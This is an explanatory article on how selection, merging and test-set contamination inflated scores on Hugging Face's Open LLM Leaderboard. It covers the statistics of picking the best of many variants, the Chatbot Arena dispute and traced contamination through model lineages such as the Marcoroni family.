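# How leaderboard selection of fine-tuned and merged language models hides lost capabilities

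## Open leaderboards and the derivative models they ranked

The developer of an open-weight language model lets anyone download the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Anyone can then change those numbers and publish the result as a new model. Most people who do this publish on the Hub, the website of the company Hugging Face, which holds far more models than a newcomer could try. Many users therefore choose with the help of a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule). From 2023 to 2025, the most important leaderboard for open-weight models was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard (LLM stands for large language model). It gave thousands of developers the same few scores to improve, and a model can gain on those scores while losing abilities that none of them measures.

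### Base models, fine-tunes, merges and lineages

A base model is a model that a developer trains from scratch on a large body of text. Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, is a base model with about 7 billion weights, or parameters. Models of that size became popular with hobbyists because they run on a single good graphics card.

A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on a smaller dataset. Matter-0.2-7B-DPO, by the user 0-hero, is a fine-tune from the Mistral family. A copy of the leaderboard's results on Hugging Face lists it as a chat model with Mistral's architecture and 7.242 billion parameters. DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, to favour answers like the better one.

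A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. The simplest method averages each weight, so a weight that is 0.20 in one Mistral 7B fine-tune and 0.40 in another becomes 0.30 in the merge. The models must have the same layout, which is one reason merging became common within families such as Mistral's.

Fine-tunes and merges are both derivatives, and the chain of parents behind a derivative is its lineage. The lineage of a model like Matter-0.2-7B-DPO runs back through earlier rounds of fine-tuning to the base model. A merge has at least two parents, so its lineage branches. The results table has a column for the base model and another called "Generation", with values from 0 to 10, which apparently counts the steps back to the start of the chain. Lineage matters because a child begins with its parent's weights. Until further training changes it, the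 child knows what the parent learned, including answers to test questions, and lacks what the parent forgot.

### How the leaderboard scored a model

The leaderboard began after a team at Hugging Face tried to reproduce the scores in other developers' papers and announcements and found it nearly impossible, according to its maintainers' post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Developers gave no code that others could rerun, and they often chose the prompts and settings that showed their model at its best. The team decided to run every model itself, on the same questions in the same order.

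A developer uploaded a model to the Hub and then submitted it to a queue. Hugging Face evaluated the models in order of arrival, using spare capacity on its research computers. It tested every model with the same settings, the same hardware and one frozen version of the Harness, a benchmarking program from the research group EleutherAI. Some users submitted many variants of a model at once.

In its final form, version 1 of the leaderboard used six tests:

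| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answer multiple-choice science questions from school exams |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer true answers to popular misconceptions |
| Winogrande | Use common sense to decide which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence |
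| GSM8K | Solve grade-school arithmetic problems that take several steps |

The leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their six test scores. A gain of six points on any one test raised the average by one point, however the developer achieved it. All six tests are in English, and none measures whether a model can write a program, hold a long conversation or refuse a dangerous request. A model that gained six points on GSM8K could therefore move up the table even if the same change ruined its French.

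Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, an interview with the lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, describes the leaderboard as quickly becoming the de facto standard for open models after its launch in summer 2023. By the relaunch a year later, Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models and counted over 2 million unique visitors in ten months. About 300,000 people used or contributed to the site each month.

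### Version 2 and the end

Hugging Face replaced the six tests in June 2024 for three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, which made it hard to tell good models apart. Some newer models also showed signs of contamination, meaning that their training data contained test questions or very similar ones. Datasets that developers used for fine-tuning included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Finally, some tests had faults, including wrong answers in MMLU and a formatting rule in GSM8K that penalized wordy models.

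Version 2 had six harder tests. MMLU-Pro has ten answer choices per question instead of MMLU's four. GPQA consists of science questions that experts wrote to be hard for anyone outside their field. MuSR contains puzzles about a thousand words long, such as murder mysteries. The other three were the hardest competition problems from the MATH collection; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks; and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about format.

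Hugging Face also changed the arithmetic behind the rank. On a question with two options, a model that guesses at random gets about 50 out of 100, so half of the scale carries no information. Version 2 rescaled each score so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Hugging Face illustrated the effect with two imaginary models. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40, which is worse than guessing, becomes 0, so B leads with an average of 5 to A's 2. The ranks of real models also shifted when the leaderboard adopted the new tests and formula.

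Rankings could change even when the tests stayed the same. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions after finding that its software had rejected correct answers to the MATH problems because of how the answers were formatted. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the correction raised the average result on that test by 4.66 percentage points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall table.

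The leaderboard closed a month later. On March 14, 2025, burtenshaw declared it "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face and pointed readers to more specialized leaderboards run by other groups, such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat models' answers. Hugging Face had evaluated more than 11,000 models in all, according to its *OpenEvals* page.

### From rank to reuse

A place near the top of the table gave a small developer free publicity. It also showed other developers which models to build on. Someone who wanted to make a new 7-billion-parameter model could sort the table by average score, fine-tune the leader or merge it with the runner-up, and submit the result. The new model started from weights that already did well on the six tests. If it scored a little higher still, it became the natural parent for the next round.

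Evidence of this loop is easy to find. When Hugging Face relaunched the leaderboard, it described some of the top models as the result of more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. Developers also treated the leaderboard as a contest. When burtenshaw announced that it was closing, one commenter, who claimed to have made the top Mistral 7B model, complained that there was now no leaderboard on which to "compete with other models". The commenter also pointed out that the top developers had been members of the open-source community, not the big providers.

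It is harder to tell how strong the loop was. The long chains show that developers kept building on one another's derivatives, but a developer may pick a parent for its licence, its popularity or a friend's recommendation as well as for its rank. Hugging Face also noticed that the community made little use of many of the models it had evaluated, including some at the top. The most popular were usually new base models from large companies, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. So a high rank did not reliably bring users. It plausibly did bring the attention of other model makers, which would be enough to sustain the loop, since they produce the next generation.

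Hugging Face tried to reduce the influence of the top spots. It hid merges from the default view, and with version 2 it added a hand-picked list of recommended models and let users vote on which submissions to evaluate first. But the vote helped models that already had attention get scored sooner, and so get more attention.

### Self-reported scores since 2026

In February 2026, Hugging Face launched the system described in its *Community Evals* (2026) rather than build another central table. Each benchmark has its own leaderboard on the Hub, and the scores come from small files in the models' repositories (the folders that hold a model's weights and documentation). A model's author can add a score, and anyone else can propose one as a change to the repository. The author can reject the proposal or hide the result. Every score carries a badge, and EvalEval, a coalition that works on evaluation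 methods, lists three kinds: author-submitted, community-submitted and independently verified.

Almost nobody seems to have earned the verified mark. On October 22, 2026, VIDRAFT, the organization behind the FINAL-Bench model, checked all the official leaderboards that had any entries. It found 1,108 results from 102 organizations on 44 boards, and none had the mark. Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, reported the audit and explained that to earn the mark, a test must run on Hugging Face's own computers with a particular program, which then issues a cryptographic proof. VIDRAFT has a stake in this because its model led 11 of the 44 boards, but those 11 results lacked the mark too. Anyone can repeat the count by downloading the rows, which include a "verified" field, as Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains.

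A score without the mark may be accurate, but readers often cannot tell how its author got it. Blanco notes that 16 of the 44 leaders gave no details of their method. Such details can affect the score. FINAL-Bench shows 100 on the mathematics test AIME 2026, which it reached by taking the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem, while its average over single attempts was 98.75. The old leaderboard prevented such differences by running every model the same way. Hugging Face acknowledges that the new system will not stop developers from training on test sets. Central testing is still possible. In November 2026, *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) described testing six open models on a long engineering benchmark entirely on Hugging Face's machines.

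Meanwhile, the number of derivatives has grown far beyond what the old queue could have handled. Hugging Face's fall 2026 report counts over 3 million public models on the Hub, with more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives over 300,000 for Qwen, so the totals evidently depend on who is counting and how. Hugging Face's figure also seems to include quantized copies, which are compressed versions of a model made without new training, so the number of fine-tunes and merges would be smaller.

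Very few of these models are downloaded often. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reported from Hugging Face's summer survey that in the first seven months of 2026, 85.6% of the models on the Hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Users still need a way to choose among so many models, and public scores remain one of the easiest.

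### Inflated scores, lost skills and biased comparisons

Critics of leaderboards tend to run three complaints together, though each could be true without the others.

One claim is that leaderboard scores are inflated, meaning a model does better on the test than its real skill warrants. To show this, a researcher has to give the model new questions of the same kind and see whether it scores as well. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* says that merged models "tend to have scores higher than their actual performance". This judgement comes from people who had run thousands of evaluations, but the page gives no measurements to support it.

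Another complaint is that models lose skills the leaderboard doesn't test. New questions on the skills already tested cannot show this, because a model may have improved at arithmetic while getting worse at French. The original model and its derivative have to take the same test of a skill that played no part in the selection. The launch of version 2 provided roughly this comparison. On GPQA, which was new to the leaderboard, Hugging Face found that the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 4.92 while the base model scored 19.67. This is good evidence that further training can make a model worse at something, but weak evidence against leaderboards, since Llama 3 was a large company's general-purpose release and not the product of repeated selection for leaderboard scores. A lower score also need not mean a lost skill. Hugging Face saw chat models fall behind their base models on the MATH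 problems too, and attributed this to the chat models' wordiness.

The remaining complaint is about comparisons between models, and it would hold even if every score were accurate. Suppose a researcher studies the fifty highest-ranked fine-tunes to learn whether fine-tuning preserves a parent model's abilities. Nearly all of them will seem to have kept those abilities, because a fine-tune that had lost much of its parent's ability on the leaderboard's tests would not have ranked in the top fifty. The sample is therefore good evidence about top-ranked models but weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. Correcting the error requires data on low-ranked models and on those that developers tried but never submitted.

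## Why the top scorer among many variants looks better than it is

A developer who makes many variants of a model and publishes only the best scorer will usually publish a score that is too flattering. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. To see why, it helps to split a score into three parts:

score = general skill + benchmark-specific gain + luck

General skill is the average score the model would get on many new questions of the same kind. Benchmark-specific gain comes from anything in the model that helps on this benchmark but not on new questions, such as a memorized answer. Luck comes from which questions are on the test. A model that can answer questions on only half of chemistry scores well if most of the test questions come from that half.

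A variant's leaderboard score combines general skill, benchmark-specific gain and luck, but the leaderboard shows only the total. The variant with the highest total will therefore tend to be above average in all three.

### How much luck a single round adds

Luck affects scores because tests are short. GSM8K, the arithmetic test on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, has 1,319 questions. If a model can solve two-thirds of all such problems, its score on a random 1,319 of them will typically be off by about 1.3 points, which is called the standard error. The leaderboard averages six tests, and their errors partly cancel, so the average score of a good 7-billion-parameter model of the time has a standard error of about 0.47 points.

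Now suppose that a developer makes N variants, all equally good, and that each one's luck is independent of the others'. The best of them should score

expected top score = true score + standard error × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It grows very slowly, staying a little below √(2 ln N).

| Variants tried | m(N) | Excess in the top score, in points |
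|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.8 |

The best of 1,000 equally good variants therefore scores about 1.5 points too high. For some models, researchers have measured gaps of ten points between old and new questions. One round of lucky selection cannot explain a gap that large, because by the same formula it would take roughly 10^100 variants.

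Real variants are not equally good, and then the winner's lead is partly deserved. If the three parts of the score vary independently and follow bell curves, the best prediction of the winner's skill shrinks its score towards the average:

predicted skill = average + (variance of skill / variance of scores) × (winner's score − average)

Suppose 1,000 variants differ in general skill with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point and in luck with a standard deviation of 0.47 points, and none has any benchmark-specific gain. The winner should lead the average by 3.6 points, of which 2.9 are skill. If the variants also differ in benchmark-specific gain, again with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's expected lead grows to 4.8 points, but only 2.2 of those are skill. The winner therefore looks better on the leaderboard than in the first case, even though it is probably a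 worse model.

Assuming that each variant's luck is independent also overstates the excess, because variants of one model answer the same questions and mostly get the same ones wrong. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, while 62% would be expected if their errors were unrelated. This is a correlation of about 0.6. A correlation of ρ multiplies the excess in the table by √(1 − ρ), so the 1.5 points for 1,000 variants would fall to just under 1. Fine-tunes of the same base model probably agree even more than these classifiers, which had different designs.

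Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess on real leaderboards using a method that allows for such correlations. They drew thousands of smaller random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again on every set, and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the benchmark's real size to estimate how much luck had raised the leader's score. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks and exceeded 1 point on seven. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. Correcting for the estimated excess reduced the average error in the leaders' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73.

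Even a slightly inflated score can decide which entry ranks first. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for the lead with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to that score. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks secret would not help, because this kind of luck doesn't depend on knowing the questions.

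### How luck builds up over generations

A model can score well on a fixed benchmark partly by luck, because its weights happen to produce right answers to those particular questions. Retesting it on the same questions would not remove that luck. Models derived from it inherit those weights, so the luck behaves like any other benchmark-specific gain and does not help on new questions.

A toy calculation shows how this can add up. Suppose a developer makes 100 children of one parent, each with the parent's true skill but with new answers to a random tenth of the questions. The best child will beat its parent by about 0.5 points on the six-test average, purely by luck. The developer then makes 100 children of that child and keeps repeating the process. Each generation loses about a tenth of the luck it inherited, because it answers a tenth of the questions afresh, but picking the best child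 more than makes up for the loss. After ten generations, or 1,000 children in total, the score is about 3.3 points too high, compared with only 1.5 points when 1,000 unrelated variants were tested in a single round.

The toy example exaggerates the excess because it treats all questions as equally hard and the children's changes as unrelated. Even so, the excess levels off at about 5 points with 100 children per generation. Repeated luck could explain a good part of many leaderboard leads, but a ten-point gap needs another explanation.

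### Beating a test by combining guesses

Combining variants can raise a test score more than choosing the best one. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed this in *The Ladder* with what they called a boosting attack, which requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many randomly filled answer sheets, looks at the scores and discards the sheets that got less than half right. The attacker then submits a new sheet that answers each question the way most of the remaining sheets did.

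On a test with 1,319 two-choice questions, the best of 100 randomly filled answer sheets should score about 53.5%. (GSM8K has the same number of questions but asks for numerical answers, so random guessing would score close to zero.) The 50 or so sheets that the attacker keeps are right about 51.1% of the time. When these sheets vote on each question, their slight lean towards the right answers adds up while their random errors mostly cancel, so the majority vote scores about 56%.

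An attacker can also use the sheets that scored below 50% by reversing their answers, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. A random sheet's score differs from one half by √(2/π) / (2√1,319) on average, or 0.011, so after the reversals each answer is right with a probability of about 0.511. Across all 100 sheets, right votes on a typical question should outnumber wrong ones by 100 × 0.022 = 2.2, with a standard deviation of 10. A bell curve with that mean and spread lies above zero 58.7% of the time, so the majority vote should score almost 9 points above chance, even though the attacker has learned nothing about how to answer the questions.

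With k sheets and n questions, the vote gains about √(k/n)/π, as long as that gain is small. The gain from choosing the single best sheet is only proportional to √(log k / n). With 1,000 sheets, the vote would reach about 76% and the best single sheet about 54.5%.

On new questions, the attacker's accuracy returns to 50%. Blum and Hardt ran their version of the attack on 12,000 random labels, and their simulated leaderboard used 4,000 of them for scoring. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but only at chance on the other 8,000.

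Merging the top scorers of a leaderboard resembles this attack, since the developer picks the models with the best public test scores and combines them. Even a vote among just the five best of 100 random sheets would gain about 5 points. But merging averages weights instead of counting votes, and a merged model can give an answer that none of its parents gave. Fine-tunes from one family also share many of their errors, so combining them gains less from luck. The biggest difference is that fine-tunes contain knowledge. Combining them can therefore also improve answers to new questions, which combining random sheets can't do. The attack proves that selection and combination can raise a score without skill, but it doesn't measure how much of any real merge's gain came about that way.

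Blum and Hardt also proposed a defence, the Ladder, which reveals a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again, so the attack gets little information. The Ladder would have done little for the Open LLM Leaderboard, because developers could download the questions, the answers and the testing program and score as many variants as they liked themselves. For the same reason, nobody knows how many unsubmitted variants developers tested for each entry.

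### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Companies with models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, could also test variants privately. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prompted the site's anonymous models to identify their makers, and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The abstract of the paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

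Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of such testing with a simulation and a real trial. The paper's summary of findings gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for the best of 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for the best of 20. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. For the real trial, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where most of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

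LMArena's operators disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen that amount arbitrarily. The operators' own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that this simulation used identical models, so only luck could separate them. It argues that real differences between variants are not a problem, because a benchmark is meant to find the best model. The operators also said that the effect of luck shrinks as new users vote on new prompts, and that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped.

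The operators have the stronger argument about luck. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. Publishing the higher of the two scores would still overstate the model's strength by about 6 points on average, as Singh and colleagues argued, but new votes would gradually remove that excess. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is harder to explain by chance.

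New votes do not remove benchmark-specific gain, however. A variant may win because it suits the tastes and habits of this site's voters, and it will then keep winning there. Singh and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the training budget fixed. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts modelled on the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, and is therefore weak evidence about the live site. The objection is fair, but the fixed prompt set makes the experiment more relevant to fixed leaderboards like Hugging Face's.

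Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still lets companies test several variants before a release, but it marks the published model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The Open LLM Leaderboard had no equivalent of these new votes because the questions in each of its tests stayed the same.

### Why contests showed so little overfitting

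People have reused test sets for decades, and the best studies of the practice found surprisingly little harm. Much of the evidence comes from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. Contestants receive the test examples without the answers and submit predictions. During the contest they see only their score on a public part of the test, while a private part decides the final ranking. Anyone who has overfitted, or adapted too closely to the public part, should score lower on the private part.

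*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at the 34 that measured plain accuracy. The two scores nearly always rose together, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions to the most popular contests, where overfitting should be worst, the scores differed by at most about 1 point. Five contests had larger average gaps, but their test sets were effectively tiny or their public and private parts held different kinds of data.

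*Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes one exception, a contestant who had a program submit slightly altered entries five times a day, the platform's limit. One entry led the public leaderboard by luck, but the contestant finished seventh on the private leaderboard. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic than Roelofs and colleagues and describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit. But some of its examples come from the contests with the largest gaps, so they don't show how common the problem is.

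Small tests are more vulnerable, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples. Four of the Open LLM Leaderboard's original six tests had fewer than 1,500, and some contests use far fewer. By 2024, the organizers of ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

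The ImageNet evidence is just as hard to explain by repeated testing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning their models against the old images for about a decade. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

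Recht and colleagues concluded that these drops occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because of overfitting. When they picked new ImageNet images that human labellers found easier to recognize, accuracy rose by about 14 points. If years of tuning had caused the drops, the newest and highest-scoring models should have dropped the most, but they dropped the least. Each point of one model's lead over another on the old images became about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 ones, and the rankings hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which would leave the rankings intact.

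These studies are good evidence that picking models by their test scores does limited damage on its own, and they fit the calculations above, in which luck from a single round adds a point or two. Mania and colleagues offer one reason the damage was so small, which is that the models were too similar for their scores to differ much by luck. Blum and Hardt suggest another, that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder.

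The studies provide much weaker evidence about language models whose developers can train on the test. A Kaggle contestant learns only one number per submission. On a test with 1,319 two-choice questions, a score gives at most about 10 bits of information and the answer key contains 1,319, so a contestant would need at least 127 submissions to learn as much as someone who has seen the key. Kaggle contestants also had good reason to avoid overfitting because the private score decided who won, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard had no private score.

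Public answers alone don't spoil a benchmark, though. The answers to the old ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues studied were also public, but those benchmarks were protected because researchers trained their models on a separate, fixed set of images and used the test images only to compare the results. Recht and colleagues suggest that this practice may have limited the range of possible models enough to prevent overfitting. Developers of language model derivatives have no fixed training set and train on whatever data they can find or generate. If that data contains the test questions and answers, a model can gain far more than it could by luck. It may then beat more capable rivals and become a parent of later models.

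## How test questions enter a family of models and are passed on

A developer may scrape test questions from the web along with billions of other pages, download them as part of a popular fine-tuning dataset, or add them to the training data on purpose. A developer who does none of these may still start from a parent model that was already trained on the test questions.

### Contamination and training on the test task

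GSM8K has a public training set as well as the test questions that leaderboards use. A model is contaminated if its training data includes any of the test questions or rewordings of them. A developer who uses only the training set, or writes similar problems, is training on the test task. This practice breaks no rule and can teach real arithmetic, though it can also teach habits that help only on GSM8K.

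*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, makes the same distinction, using "benchleaking" for test examples in the training data and "benchmaxxing" for tuning a model to a benchmark without them. A benchmaxxed model does worse on altered questions, while a model trained on leaked examples may recite test questions that were not in its prompt.

Training data can closely match a benchmark even if nobody copied its questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of test questions leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data that still point to the answers. *Soft contamination*, a study of the open model Olmo 3, found training data so close to major reasoning benchmarks that it amounted to samples from their test sets.

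Accidental contamination often starts with the base model, because developers train base models on crawls of the web, where people post benchmark questions. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) collects reports from 23 contributors, including 317 cases in which part of a test set turned up in a training corpus or a model. All six tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard appear in the collection. Contributors found material from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and Winogrande in Common Crawl, a web archive used to build many training sets. But a case counts however few questions leaked, so the collection doesn't show how much any model's score rose.

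### TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback and Nectar

Test questions entered models more directly through fine-tuning datasets. UltraFeedback, which developers use for preference training such as DPO, contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four rated answers from different language models. Its makers took the prompts from several existing collections, including TruthfulQA, the leaderboard's test of popular misconceptions.

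Users reported that TruthfulQA prompts had leaked into UltraFeedback. Other language models had written the answers, so a model trained on UltraFeedback did not just copy TruthfulQA's reference answers. The prompts could still help a lot, because an answer that rejects a misconception would presumably get the better rating, and DPO would then train the model to prefer true answers to questions on the test.

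natolambert, in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, warned the leaderboard's maintainers. The warning named Zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model from Hugging Face's own H4 team, and a model that natolambert's colleagues were building at AI2, the Allen Institute for AI. The maintainers asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

The problem came up again when users examined the top 7-billion-parameter models. In the discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, they reported that Nectar, another preference dataset, also contained TruthfulQA prompts, and they traced it through a series of models. The user viethq188 had fine-tuned LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO on Nectar. The merge trinity-v1 contained LeoScorpius, go-bruins-v2.1.1 was built on trinity-v1, and a model from GreenNode contained go-bruins.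 The later models could therefore have been contaminated even if their makers never used Nectar themselves.

SaylorTwift, the maintainer who led the work on contamination, ran an unfinished detection tool on the suspected models and concluded that they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA. Hugging Face flagged the models and began to hide flagged models by default. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, from the company Upstage, was also on the users' list, but Upstage had used a version of UltraFeedback from which AI2 had removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Argilla, a data company, also published a cleaned version, and YodelJudo suggested it to the developer of another affected model in *TruthfulQA contamination*. The cleaned data could not repair existing models or their descendants.

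Some users were puzzled because they liked the flagged models. One who played fantasy games with chatbots found go-bruins better than anything else they had tried, including models three times its size. Another user also liked it, but guessed from personal tests that its true average was closer to 66 than to the 75 on the leaderboard. Both users could be right, because a good model can still have an inflated score.

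### The Marcoroni family

rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* alleges that one contaminated model, Marcoroni-7B-v3, had spread through the leaderboard before anybody flagged it. The following family tree comes from the models' own pages and users' comments. A plus sign marks a merge, and a line without one marks further fine-tuning.

```
una-cybertron-7b-v2 (suspected) + MetaMath-Mistral-7B
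└─ MetaMath-Cybertron + Starling-LM-7B-alpha (suspected)
   └─ MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling
      └─ Marcoroni-7B-v3 (suspected) + Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 (flagged ancestor)
         └─ Marcoro14-7B-slerp
            └─ distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp + UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 (suspected)
               └─ Beagle14-7B
                  └─ NeuralBeagle14-7B
```

According to its developer's *Model Card for una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16*, una-cybertron led the 7B models on December 5, 2023, with an average score of 69.67. NeuralBeagle14, seven steps further down the family tree, was out by January 16, 2024, about six weeks later.

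The evidence against una-cybertron is weak. Hugging Face had flagged version 3 of the model but not version 2, the one in the tree, and rishiraj argued that the two shared a dataset. But version 2 probably did not bring in the TruthfulQA prompts. The tags on fblgit's *una-cybertron-7b-v2-bf16* list AI2's cleaned copy of UltraFeedback, while those on fblgit's *una-cybertron-7b-v1-fp16* list the original. Q-bert later merged una-cybertron with a mathematics model in *MetaMath-Cybertron*, then added the chat model Starling in *MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling*. One commenter called Starling contaminated but gave no evidence.

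Marcoroni is harder to judge. Its developers trained it on a further 32,000 prompts that they never shared, as debackerl pointed out in *Why use Marcoroni?*, so nobody outside could check them for test questions. One user noted that Marcoroni scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than its parent. Preference training on clean data can also make a model more truthful, so such a gain is possible without a leak, though the user called it impossible. But 5 points is a lot for this family. In the results mlabonne published in *NeuralBeagle14-7B*, two later rounds of preference training added only 1.5 and 0.9 points. Users also suspected a GSM8K leak, but there is an innocent explanation. MetaMath-Mistral-7B was trained on rewritten questions from GSM8K's training set, which is training on the test task.

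The best evidence concerns an ancestor that rishiraj's original post did not mention. In *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, mlabonne merged Marcoroni with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1. A catalogue entry, *Mistral 7B Merge 14 v0.1* (2023), describes that model as a blend of 14 Mistral variants, which was then merged with trinity-v1. Because trinity-v1 contained LeoScorpius, Marcoro14 can be traced back to Nectar's TruthfulQA prompts whether or not Marcoroni was contaminated. Argilla gave Marcoro14 further preference training. In *Beagle14-7B*, mlabonne merged the result with UNA-TheBeagle, which a commenter called suspect while admitting there was no proof. mlabonne then trained that merge again to make NeuralBeagle14.

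This establishes exposure to leaked material, but nobody measured how much of it remained after so many merges. The scores are weak evidence at best. NeuralBeagle14 averaged 74.7 on the leaderboard's six tests, 13.8 points more than Mistral 7B, the family's base model. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from TruthfulQA (up 27.8 points) and GSM8K (up 32.5), while MMLU rose by only 0.4. A leak of TruthfulQA and GSM8K would produce this pattern, but so would legitimate training in conversation and arithmetic.

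The developers disagreed about what to do. fblgit, who had made una-cybertron, called the flagging a witch hunt and argued that samples from GSM8K could not give a model "2 whole points on ARC". fblgit added that if Hugging Face flagged models for leaked mathematics questions, it would have to flag the top 50 models of that size, and that it would be better to replace GSM8K. mlabonne agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad tests and thought that the new merges worked better than clean models. But mlabonne asked Hugging Face to flag all the models in question, including mlabonne's own, and wrote, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models".

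### Deliberate contamination

An experiment by Daniel Hromada in Berlin bears on fblgit's argument about ARC. Hromada slightly modified about 1,200 puzzles of the kind used in Winogrande and used them for preference training. The parent model was NeuralMarcoro14-7B, another member of the Marcoroni family. In the discussion *so whats the hypothesis?*, Hromada explained that this model dominated the leaderboard at the time, and admitted not knowing what "flagged" meant.

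Hromada made no secret of the method. The page for the first model, *UDKai_Garrulus*, describes it as "intentionally contaminated" and reports that it was the first 7B model to average more than 75. Hromada (2024), in *udkai_Turdus*, presented a milder version that had gone through the puzzles once instead of twice, with scores for the five tests that did not come from Winogrande:

| Test | NeuralMarcoro14 | Turdus | Change |
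|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |

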